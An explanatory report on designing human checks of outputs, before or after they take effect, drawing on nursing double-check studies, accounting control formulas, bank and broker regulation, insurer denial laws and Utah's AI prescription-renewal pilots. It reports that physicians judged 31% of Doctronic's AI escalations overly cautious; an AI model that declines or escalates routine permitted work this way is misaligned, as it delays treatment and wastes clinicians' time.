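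In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks. Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

Cymek reviews earlier experiments that suggest when people put in less effort. In a quality-control task, people who saw a reliable partner's ratings did much less checking of their own, but people who went first, or went second without seeing the ratings, did not. In a proofreading task, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when following a highly reliable colleague, but not when following a less reliable one. Effort can also fall when two people work at the same time. In a simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring automated decisions together checked no more of them than one person did alone.

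These results give little evidence that people check less carefully because another check will follow. It seems more likely that the second checker will rely on the first. Cymek's groups were too small to detect anything but large differences. Each session also lasted about an hour, so employees who have worked alongside a quality team for years may behave differently. Still, the mortgage bank can easily hide the approver's name and notes until the quality reviewer has reached a verdict.

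Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. The second nurse therefore prevented only about 29% of the errors, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

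One likely reason is that the second check often isn't independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses treating children in hospital. The nurses almost always did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. Many checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse had information from the first that could influence the result. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with a check by one nurse. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 medicines.

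A signature doesn't show how much a person checked, either. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid medicines, the typical participant carried out only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to proper checks.

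It is uncertain how much an independent second check would help. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2020) found only one high-quality study in which double-checking reduced errors, and none that showed a difference in harm to patients. But most of the studies it compared did not establish whether nurses were checking independently. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) reasonably objects that a shortage of good studies is not evidence that the method fails. Hospitals have better grounds for abandoning primed checks, in which the second nurse already knows the first nurse's result, than independent ones.

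### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason created the best-known picture of layered protection. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the error. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or system, such as an employee who approves a letter without reading it. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by managers, designers and others, and can go unnoticed for years. If the mortgage bank cuts its staff, that one decision can open a hole in two slices, because both the employee who approves letters and the reviewer who samples them may have too little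 time.

The engineer Nancy Leveson objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent and the holes line up partly by chance. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) sets out this criticism and others. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that such a model encourages firms to improve each part separately and neglect how the parts work together. Other critics find the model too vague because it doesn't define for investigators what counts as a slice or a hole in a real organisation.

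Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends Reason's model. He accepts that real barriers are often not fully independent, but says this is not a flaw in the model. In his view, major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, usually for organisational reasons, rather than through extremely unlikely coincidences. Reason wrote that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, which is hard to reconcile with purely random holes in the barriers.

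Reason's explanation allows for common causes, but the familiar drawing doesn't show them, so a reader can easily assume that every extra slice brings the same benefit. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), Perneger surveyed 85 professionals who knew the model well. Of these, 89% thought plugging a hole would make healthcare safer, but only 32% thought adding a slice would. Perneger counted both answers as correct. For the mortgage bank, a new slice would help only if it caught some of the interest errors that the existing slices miss.

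Reason said that no experiment could refute the model and that he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. A firm can use the model to look for decisions that weaken several layers at once, but not to estimate how many errors will remain.

### Reliability formulas for accounting controls

Accounting researchers had tried to calculate this long before. Barry Cushing set out a formula in 1974, following an earlier working paper, *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems* (1973). Vasarhelyi (1980), in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*, reproduces it. In simpler notation, the share of records that are correct after a control is:

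R₁ = R₀ × q + R₀ × (1 − q) × k + (1 − R₀) × d

R₀ is the share that were correct before the control. The control leaves a share q of those alone and raises a false alarm on the rest. Staff recognise a share k of the false alarms and change nothing. The share of errors that the control detects and staff correct is d, which Cushing splits into two probabilities.

Cushing's formula also counts the correct outputs that a check makes wrong, which the residual-error formula leaves out. Suppose the mortgage bank's pre-action check wrongly flags 5% of the 98,000 correct drafts, and employees introduce errors into 2% of those 4,900. That creates 98 new errors, so 698 wrong letters go out instead of 600.

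According to Vasarhelyi, Bodnar criticised this approach in 1975 for simply multiplying probabilities, and questioned whether controls were statistically independent. Collusion is the clearest problem. A firm may require one employee to request a payment and another to approve it, but the approval gives no protection if the two are stealing together. An AI system and its checker can also fail together, without any intent to deceive, if both rely on the same wrong record.

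*Reliability Evaluation and Design of AICS* (Mohamed, Qureshi and Behnezhad, 2005) surveys reliability models for accounting controls. Vasarhelyi instead proposed a matrix showing how likely each control is to catch each type of error. The earlier table of visible errors and interest errors is a small version. Such a matrix can reveal that several controls are weak against the same error, which an average sensitivity would hide. But a full version soon becomes unmanageable. Vasarhelyi's own short lists of business cycles, objectives, departments, controls and errors already allow 18,000 combinations. The matrix also can't include errors that nobody has thought of yet.

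## What should be checked before the action, and what can wait?

A check before the action takes staff time and delays every output, including the correct ones, so a firm has to choose which outputs to check beforehand. The choice depends mainly on how much harm an error could do and how much of that harm a later correction could undo. Some laws settle this for particular decisions, such as refusing to pay for medical treatment, but leave most others to firms.

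### Five criteria

Severity is the harm an error does if nobody corrects it. The £990 letter left a borrower with a shortfall and perhaps a car lease she couldn't afford, while a wrong drug dose could kill a patient.

Reversibility is the share of that harm a later correction can undo. A bank can refund a fee in full, but it may never recover a payment once a fraudster has withdrawn the money.

How quickly an error is found matters because the harm often grows in the meantime. If a bank overcharges a customer by $50 a month, it owes her $50 if it finds the mistake after one month and $1,200 if it takes two years. A faulty system also repeats the mistake with other customers until someone notices.

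High volume is a reason to check outputs before they take effect, because a fault reaches more people, but it also makes those checks harder to staff. If an employee can review 84 letters a day and the system drafts 100, the backlog grows by 16 letters a day. After 20 working days, a new letter waits almost four days for approval.

A day's delay matters little to someone waiting for an annual statement but a great deal to a patient who needs urgent treatment. Sometimes delay defeats the purpose of the action. If software flags a payment as possibly going to a fraudster, the bank can hold the payment at once and have an employee review the hold an hour later, because the bank can release a payment it has held but may not recover one it has sent.

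### A decision rule

These criteria fit into a simple rule. A firm should check an output first if:

p × d₁ × L > review cost + delay cost

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d₁ is the share of errors the check catches, and L is the loss avoided by catching an error before the action instead of later. Suppose 1% of a lender's letters are wrong and an employee catches 70% of the errors. Reading a letter costs $5 and the delay costs another $15.

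| Loss avoided per error caught | Expected benefit of checking one letter | Cost of checking one letter | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $3.50 | $20 | No |
| $2,857 | $20 | $20 | Break-even |
| $5,000 | $35 | $20 | Yes |

The lender should count its customers' losses in L as well as its own. Otherwise it will check too little whenever customers bear most of the harm.

L is smaller than the full harm, H, if later review would have repaired some of it. With the symbols from the residual-error formula, where s is the share of outputs reviewed later, d₂ the sensitivity of that review and r the share of found errors that the firm can reverse:

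L = H × (1 − s × d₂ × r)

If H is $5,000 and the lender later reviews 10% of its letters, catches 80% of the errors in them and can reverse half of those, L is $4,800. The early check is then worth $33.60 a letter. If the lender later reviews every letter and can reverse all the harm it finds, L falls to $1,000 and the early check is worth $7 a letter. Full later review has its own cost, but it can replace an early check when the harm is reversible, though not when r is close to zero.

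A lender that looks only at the average loss can miss the letters that most need a check. Suppose an error would cost $500 in 95% of letters and $20,000 in the other 5%. The average is $1,475, so checking a typical letter is worth about $10, and the lender might decide to check none. But checking one of the $20,000 letters is worth $140. The lender should sort its letters by possible loss and check those where the loss would exceed the break-even point of $2,857.

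The rule also leaves out false alarms. If the employee wrongly holds back 5% of correct letters, and each mistaken hold costs $100 to sort out, that adds about $5 to the cost of checking each letter. The $5,000 letters are still worth checking. If a mistaken hold costs $400, the total cost of checking each letter rises to almost $40, and the $5,000 letters are no longer worth checking.

Automating a check before the action can make it worthwhile for low-value outputs. For letters where an error costs $500, a human check would lose money at any volume. Suppose an automated check has the same 70% sensitivity, costs $50,000 to build and one cent per letter to run, and adds no noticeable delay. It would save about $3.49 per letter and pay for itself after roughly 14,300 letters.

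### Rare catastrophic losses

The rule is much less useful when errors are very rare and the losses are very large. Suppose a bank's system sends payments, and one in a million contains an error that loses $50 million. If a check catches 70% of these errors, it is worth $35 per payment, the same as for the $5,000 letters. If the true error rate is one in ten million, the check is worth only $3.50. The bank would need about three million payments without such an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, and it has to choose a control long before it has that evidence.

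The 70% figure for sensitivity is doubtful too, because the bank may have measured it on common errors, while its reviewers have never seen a catastrophic one. In the experiment with images of blood cells, students missed a larger share of cancerous cells when those cells were rarer.

Expected loss also treats one loss of $50 million as equal to 10,000 losses of $5,000. A small bank could absorb the smaller losses over several years, but the large one could make it fail. Some harms, such as a death, have no agreed price.

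Even a worthwhile check may look wasteful. If the bank sends a million payments a year, checking them all at $20 each costs $20 million. If one payment in a million contains a catastrophic error, about 37% of years would have none. Managers who see the cost but not the benefit may drop the check.

One remedy is for the bank to check every output above a set severity limit, however unlikely an error seems. If the bank requires approval only for payments over $100,000, and these are one in a thousand, the checks would cost $20,000 a year. An error in any other payment can lose at most $100,000, so at the same error rate a check would be worth seven cents. The bank also needs a limit on the daily total, or a fault could send thousands of payments just below the threshold. Brokers put comparable limits on trading orders.

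### Shavell on regulation and liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) examines a similar choice in law, between requiring precautions before an accident and letting victims sue afterwards. It identifies four factors that determine which works better.

One factor is knowledge. A factory owner often knows more than a regulator about the factory's risks and the cost of reducing them. Liability lets the owner choose the precautions, whereas a regulator with poor information may require too much or too little.

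The case for regulation is also stronger when the injurer can't pay for all the harm or might escape a lawsuit. A firm with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, even if it causes $10 million of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. If victims sue only half the time, the firm expects to pay $500,000 for each $10 million accident, or 5% of the harm.

The last factor is administrative cost, which usually favours liability. A regulator has to inspect firms whether or not they would have caused an accident, while courts deal only with cases where someone claims harm.

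*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that neither liability nor safety regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is therefore generally better for society.

Shavell's argument is about choosing between legal instruments, not about when an employee should read a letter, so it applies only partly to checks within a firm. Checking an output before the action is somewhat like regulation, while reviewing it later is closer to liability.

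The chance of escaping a lawsuit is the factor that applies most directly to AI outputs, because checking a small sample misses most errors, just as many injurers are never sued. An injurer's inability to pay resembles irreversible harm, since in both cases the victim never recovers everything she lost. But an organization that can afford any compensation may still be unable to undo the harm from a missed cancer diagnosis.

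Shavell's argument about knowledge applies less well here. Shavell compares what two parties know about the same risk, whereas a later reviewer knows more than the pre-action checker mainly because time has passed. Administrative costs also differ. Complaint handling, like a lawsuit, costs money only when someone raises a problem, but a firm pays for sample reviews whether or not anything has gone wrong.

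The largest gap concerns incentives. Liability reduces accidents because people who expect to pay for harm take more care beforehand, but the prospect of a review next month does not make an AI system draft letters more carefully. Later review can still influence the managers who choose the system and the employees who approve its drafts, and it can lead someone to correct the system. A firm that relies on later review should therefore make sure that the findings reach people who can act on them.

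### When a rule applies and when someone examines compliance

A legal duty can apply before an AI system goes live even if nobody examines compliance until later. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, call these "rule timing" and "scrutiny timing". They divide the life of a system into three stages: before training, between training and launch, and after launch. An authority can examine compliance at the stage a rule covers or later, but not earlier, which leaves six possible combinations:

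| The rule covers | Examined before training | Examined between training and launch | Examined after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The period before training, such as a ban on using certain data | A licensing body checks the planned data | An assessor checks the data before launch | An authority investigates the data after harm appears |
| The trained system, such as a duty to test it | Impossible | A regulator reviews the tests before launch | A regulator reviews the tests after launch |
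| Results in use, such as a limit on unequal lending | Impossible | Impossible | A regulator measures actual lending |

Gillis and colleagues express the differences mathematically. A lender chooses a policy, f, after seeing its training data, τ. A rule that applies before training can only restrict f to a fixed set of policies, because nobody has seen the data yet. A rule on the trained system can restrict f to a set that depends on τ, so a regulator can ask whether the lender could have chosen a better policy given the data. A rule on results applies to what f did in the actual state of the world, θ, which includes events the lender could not control.

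They argue that rules on trained systems are especially promising. It may be impossible to test a loan officer's judgement in advance, but a regulator can run an algorithm on thousands of cases before any customer applies. Such a test also separates bad conduct from bad luck. If a recession causes many defaults, a regulator that looks only at results might punish a lender whose policy was reasonable. But the test is informative only if its data resemble real use, which the mortgage bank's old requests did not.

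A regulator can save money by examining a system only after a warning sign. Suppose a full examination costs $100,000, a check of lending results costs $5,000, and one lender in ten has worrying results. Checking every lender's results and fully examining only those with worrying results costs an average of $15,000 per lender. However, some customers will already have been harmed by then, and lenders whose harm does not appear in the results will not be examined.

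Gillis and colleagues write about whole systems, but the distinction also applies to single outputs. A law can require an employee to approve each letter before the bank sends it, and an inspector can examine the approval records a year later. Only the approval is a pre-action check, and the later inspection doesn't justify delaying the approval.

### US bank guidance on validation

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, which the US Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, states that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". An urgent business need may justify using a model sooner, but the bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected by those limitations, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

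The exception involves the same trade-off between harm and delay, but for a whole system. Suppose a new scam starts to get past a bank's fraud model. The bank might use a replacement before validation is complete, because every day of delay costs its customers money. It would still have to finish validating the new model, but until then it could apply the model only to payments below a certain size and compare the model's decisions with investigators' findings each day.

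How deeply a bank validates a model depends on the model's materiality, which reflects its purpose and how much the bank's business depends on its output. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The guidance also recommends assessing risk across models, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions.

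Because the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, it would not apply to the system that drafts the mortgage bank's letters. Its definition of a model also excludes fixed rules and simple arithmetic, so it would not cover software that recalculates each payment. For anything outside its scope, the Federal Reserve text leaves banks to choose controls through their own risk management.

The guidance has little legal force of its own, because supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When the OCC announced it, the three agencies planned to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI that the guidance does not cover.

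### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

In November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners that covers most of what the April guidance left out. The OCC adopted the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's future potential. The framework is most relevant to generative AI and agents, since the April guidance still applies to other models.

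Its main principle is that uses where failure would have more serious consequences may need tighter limits on what the system can do alone, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

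The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the relevant factors could include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers, the system's autonomy and the breadth of its permissions. A bank may classify a use before launch and again after a material change. The invented mortgage bank might apply these factors as follows, though the ranking and controls are its own and not the OCC's:

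| Use of AI | Likely harm from an error | Can the bank reverse it? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising manuals for staff | An employee follows a wrong instruction | Usually | Later sample |
| Refunding fees of up to £50 | The bank loses £50 | Rarely worth trying | Hard block above £50, later sample |
| Drafting payment-pause letters | A borrower makes plans using a wrong figure | Partly | Recalculation of every payment, approval for unusual cases |
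| Sending payments to other banks | A customer loses savings | Often not | Approval before each large payment |

The bank puts the letter system, which only drafts, in a higher tier than the refund system, which acts without approval. It does so because the most a small refund can cost is known, while the harm from a misleading letter has no known limit. Ranking the systems by how many steps they take on their own would have reversed the order. Agents that take many steps also need controls on the whole sequence.

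Morrison Foerster notes that the level of human involvement may depend on the consequences of an action, whether it can be reversed, and the operating volume. Even for important systems, the framework allows a person either to supervise the system (human on the loop) or to approve each output (human in the loop). Monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm, which an average error rate would not show.

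The framework binds banks even less directly than the April guidance does. It is a resource for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks don't have to adopt the tiers or treat AI as a separate category of risk, but they can use the framework to anticipate what an examiner may ask. Existing laws on lending, privacy and consumer protection apply in full whether or not a bank uses it.

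Examiners may also pay less attention to small errors than customers would like. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that new standards direct examiners to focus on material financial risks. A £20 monthly shortfall on one mortgage is not a material risk to a bank, although thousands of such errors might be. The bank should not treat an examiner's silence about its letters as evidence that they are correct.

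### Approval of brokers' communications

Brokers' communications with customers show how a binding rule can divide outputs between approval first and review later. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for US brokers and can fine, suspend or expel firms that break them. Its Rule 2210 divides written communications mainly by audience:

| Type | Audience | Timing of review |
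|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | In general, a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, approves it before use |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Risk-based supervision and review under Rule 3110 |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm sets procedures; if it doesn't review everything first, it must train staff and carry out follow-up checks |

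Firms don't have to approve some communications, including some posts in interactive online forums and material that neither makes a recommendation nor promotes the firm's products or services, but they must still supervise them. FINRA began a broad review of its rulebook in 2025, so a firm should check the current wording before relying on a threshold or exception.

Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. For correspondence, a firm can focus on riskier messages, for example by reading every message that mentions a guaranteed return and sampling the rest. Under the rule's supplementary material, merely opening a message is not sufficient review.

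The decision rule helps explain the threshold of 25 people. A supervisor who approves an advertisement reads one text however many people receive it, but the benefit of the check grows with the number of recipients. If an error costs each recipient $500 and the other figures stay the same, the check is worth $3.50 for one recipient and $91 for 26. If the check costs $20, it is worthwhile for six or more recipients. The threshold is only a rough substitute for this calculation because it doesn't depend on how severe an error would be. A single customer could lose her savings because of an unsuitable recommendation that didn't require approval first.

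Chatbots make the division harder to apply. FINRA's advertising guidance of May 2024 treats a chatbot's messages as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. A personal answer to one customer would normally be correspondence. But if the chatbot gives 26 retail investors the same product description within 30 days, it looks like a retail communication that needs approval.

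A firm can have a supervisor approve a standard description and require the chatbot to use it word for word. If the chatbot rewrites the description for every customer, the approval covers only the version the supervisor read. The firm must then either hold each new answer for approval, which would make a live conversation impractical, or restrict what the chatbot can discuss. Software can check each answer for forbidden claims, and staff can review conversations afterwards, but neither automatically satisfies a rule that requires a principal's approval.

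FINRA's *GenAI* (2026) confirms that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. To help firms meet those rules, it suggests that they monitor prompts and answers, store logs, record which version of a model they used, and have people check regularly for errors or bias. These suggestions add no new requirements. If a firm uses generative AI to supervise its communications, its procedures may need to address the model's accuracy and reliability.

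### Denying and approving medical treatment

Health insurers often decide before treatment whether they will pay for it. Some US laws let software approve a request but require a clinician to make any decision to refuse it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI system or other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

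One sentence of California's SB 1120 allows only a clinician to determine medical necessity, which could include approvals if read alone. But the law explicitly bans software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, and the state's older law likewise allows only clinicians to deny or modify requests. Software therefore usually approves clear cases and refers the rest to clinicians.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older and disabled Americans, have a similar asymmetry. If a plan expects to refuse a request wholly or partly on medical grounds, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review it before the plan announces the decision. Arizona law sets a higher standard for the review, requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

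The decision rule explains much of this difference. Suppose 5% of both denials and approvals are wrong, a clinician catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs $150 ($50 in time and $100 in delay). If a wrong denial does $20,000 of harm to a patient, reviewing a denial prevents $700 of harm on average, well above the cost of the review. If a wrong approval costs the insurer $1,000, reviewing an approval saves only $35 on average. The insurer should therefore review every denial and let the approvals through.

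An approval is also consistent with the request of a clinician who has seen the patient. If a denial took effect without another medical review, software would overrule the only professional who had examined the case. This is a weaker reason for reviewing denials if the treating provider profits from unnecessary care or submitted the request without much thought.

Who bears the loss explains the asymmetry between denials and approvals better than reversibility does. A wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, so the insurer already has a reason to look for such errors. A wrong denial saves the insurer money and harms the patient, who may not know that she can appeal. Reversibility is only part of the explanation, because an insurer can reverse a denial on appeal, although the patient may be sicker by then. It often can't reverse an approval, because California generally prevents a plan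 from withdrawing its authorisation once a provider has given the treatment in good faith.

Shavell's point about injurers who escape lawsuits applies literally here. If few patients challenge wrong denials, an insurer that considers only its own costs will review too few denials before issuing them. A legal requirement to review denials in advance can correct this where the threat of later claims does not.

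Easy approvals still carry some risk, because unnecessary surgery can injure a patient and thousands of wrong approvals can raise premiums for everyone. An insurer can send requests for the riskiest procedures to a clinician before approval and review a sample of approved requests afterwards. Even with a clinician checking denials, SB 1120 requires insurers to periodically review the performance and outcomes of their AI tools.

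## When can approval of every output give way to review afterwards?

A firm that launches a new AI system doesn't know how often the system will be wrong, so it can't tell whether approving every output is worth the effort. It can start by having a person approve every output and counting the errors, then switch to reviewing outputs after they take effect if there are few enough errors. Utah is testing this approach on prescription renewals with two companies. Doctronic is already operating, and Legion Health is about to start.

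Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily lift some state rules so a company can test an AI product. It signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), renewals began that December, though most accounts date the pilot from January 2026. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more months.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

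The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. She then answers an AI system's questions about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health, and the system applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew the prescription. She pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and receives a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days.

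The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, allows the AI to renew only medicines on an approved list of about 190. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

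The software must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the medicine is causing complications. It must also do so if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Possible drug interactions also send a case to a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026). The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

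Pharmacists can escalate too, because they are told that each renewal came from an AI system. They therefore remain a check before renewals take effect, even after physicians stop approving them, but they may know little about a patient beyond her past medicines.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
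| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases every quarter, the whole system once a year |

Two published accounts of these phases contradict the agreement. Nonalgorithmic reports that the counts of 250 and 1,000 apply to each group of medicines, but the agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", so the count covers all medicines together. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have adopted a stricter count later.

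An overall count gives little evidence about any one medicine. If the first 250 patients each renewed one medicine, each medicine on the list would average 1.3 patients. If 2% of patients take a blood thinner, physicians would see about five such renewals in phase one. Even if all five were correct, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. Counting 250 patients for each group of medicines would avoid this problem, though rarely used medicines might take years to reach that number.

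Phase two is a sensible intermediate step because the harm from a wrong renewal usually grows with each dose. If a physician finds the mistake the next day, the patient can stop after one or two tablets of a 90-day supply. But the agreement sets no deadline for the retrospective review, and a physician who reviews the case two months later can prevent much less of the harm.

### Legion Health's pass marks

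Legion, a virtual psychiatric clinic, will renew medicines such as common antidepressants for patients who are stable on them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI will not handle new prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics. It must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a clinician.

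Legion's phases resemble Doctronic's but are measured in requests instead of patients, and they have numerical thresholds. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling follows. Constantin (2026) reports in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the pilot had not started as of 2 December 2026, but that Legion planned to launch it by year-end.

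A company that only just passes has proved less than the thresholds suggest:

| | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Required agreement | Over 98% | Over 99% |
| Most disagreements allowed | 4 | 9 |
| Disagreement rate at that limit | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 95% upper bound on the true rate | About 3.6% | About 1.6% |

If the true disagreement rate were 1.6%, physicians would dispute 1,600 of every 100,000 renewals. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2% after the first phase, the state could allow only one disagreement in 250 renewals. To be equally confident that it was below 1% after the second phase, the state could allow only four in 1,000.

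A stricter limit would also fail more good systems. The chance of passing Legion's existing thresholds depends on the true disagreement rate:

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

The first phase is a weak check, because a system with a rate of 2%, twice the intended maximum, passes it almost half the time. The second phase would nearly always stop that system, but only after hundreds of patients had received renewals without prior approval.

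### Doctronic's results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. News reports gave two figures for how often physicians agreed with the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%. Fierce Healthcare's account of the state's data sheet shows that both are correct, because they count different things. For every 1,000 recommended renewals:

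| Outcome | Renewals |
|---|---|
| First physician approved | 910 |
| First physician wanted more information, second physician approved | 60 |
| Neither physician approved | 30 |

The 91% counts only the first physician's opinion, while the 97% also counts cases where a second physician sided with the AI.

The second figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 910 approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, another 46 would have been disputed, and both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the total.

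Even the 97% would fail Legion's first threshold, though the comparison is loose because Legion will handle fewer kinds of medicine and its AI may do better. The gap between 91% and 97% also suggests a problem with the threshold itself. If competent physicians disagree with each other about more than 2% of renewals, even a perfect system could fail a test based on one physician's opinion. Legion and the state need to decide before the first case whether a second opinion counts, or they will be able to choose the more convenient figure later.

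Physicians agreed with the AI less often when it declined to renew. They considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious. An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and may delay treatment, but it is usually much safer than a wrong renewal.

Nonalgorithmic, citing an investigation published by the radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September 2026. That is at most about a quarter, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two percentages are probably based on different sets of requests. The 72% appears to describe cases in which the AI reached a decision, while the 2,317 may include requests that patients abandoned or that failed the identity check.

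In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. If these 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is at least 2.2%, close to the 3% that neither physician approved in the first five months.

Doctronic's own physicians carried out the reviews behind the five-month results, and the company reported the later data to the state. The company has also publicly cited 97% agreement and no adverse events. The state has since begun its own review of the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians. At last report, around August 2026, the pilot was still in phase one. The state requires consistent safety before phase two can begin, so reaching 250 patients may not have been enough to end phase one.

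An absence of adverse events in phase one is weak evidence that phase three will be safe. A physician could stop each dangerous renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the results reflect the safety of the AI and the physician together. The 13 flagged renewals are a better guide to what might happen without prior approval.

An earlier state update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that about three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated the risk in each reported disagreement as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

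### Why agreement is not the same as correctness

A high agreement rate, like a low override rate, can hide missed errors. If 20 of an AI's 1,000 recommended renewals are wrong, and the physician objects to five of those and to five correct ones, the physician agrees with 99% of the recommendations but lets 15 wrong renewals pass.

The physician and the AI may also be missing the same information. In Doctronic's five-month results, the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes, and a recent blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, which can make the drug unsafe. If nobody has told her the result, she can answer every question truthfully and the AI will have no reason to escalate. A physician who reads the same answers will probably approve the renewal, and the case will count as an agreement.

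The main criticism that Jaiswal and colleagues made in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026 was that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." According to Nonalgorithmic, they noted that public materials do not show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes.

The state had considered the same gap three months earlier. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a full health record may contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes, whereas Surescripts mainly shows which medicines a patient has collected. It also accepts that this history is most useful in managing long-term illness, which the pilot does.

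The Office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why. It feared that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also pointed out that other services often renew prescriptions with limited information. In Utah, for example, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of some medicines without the prescriber's approval.

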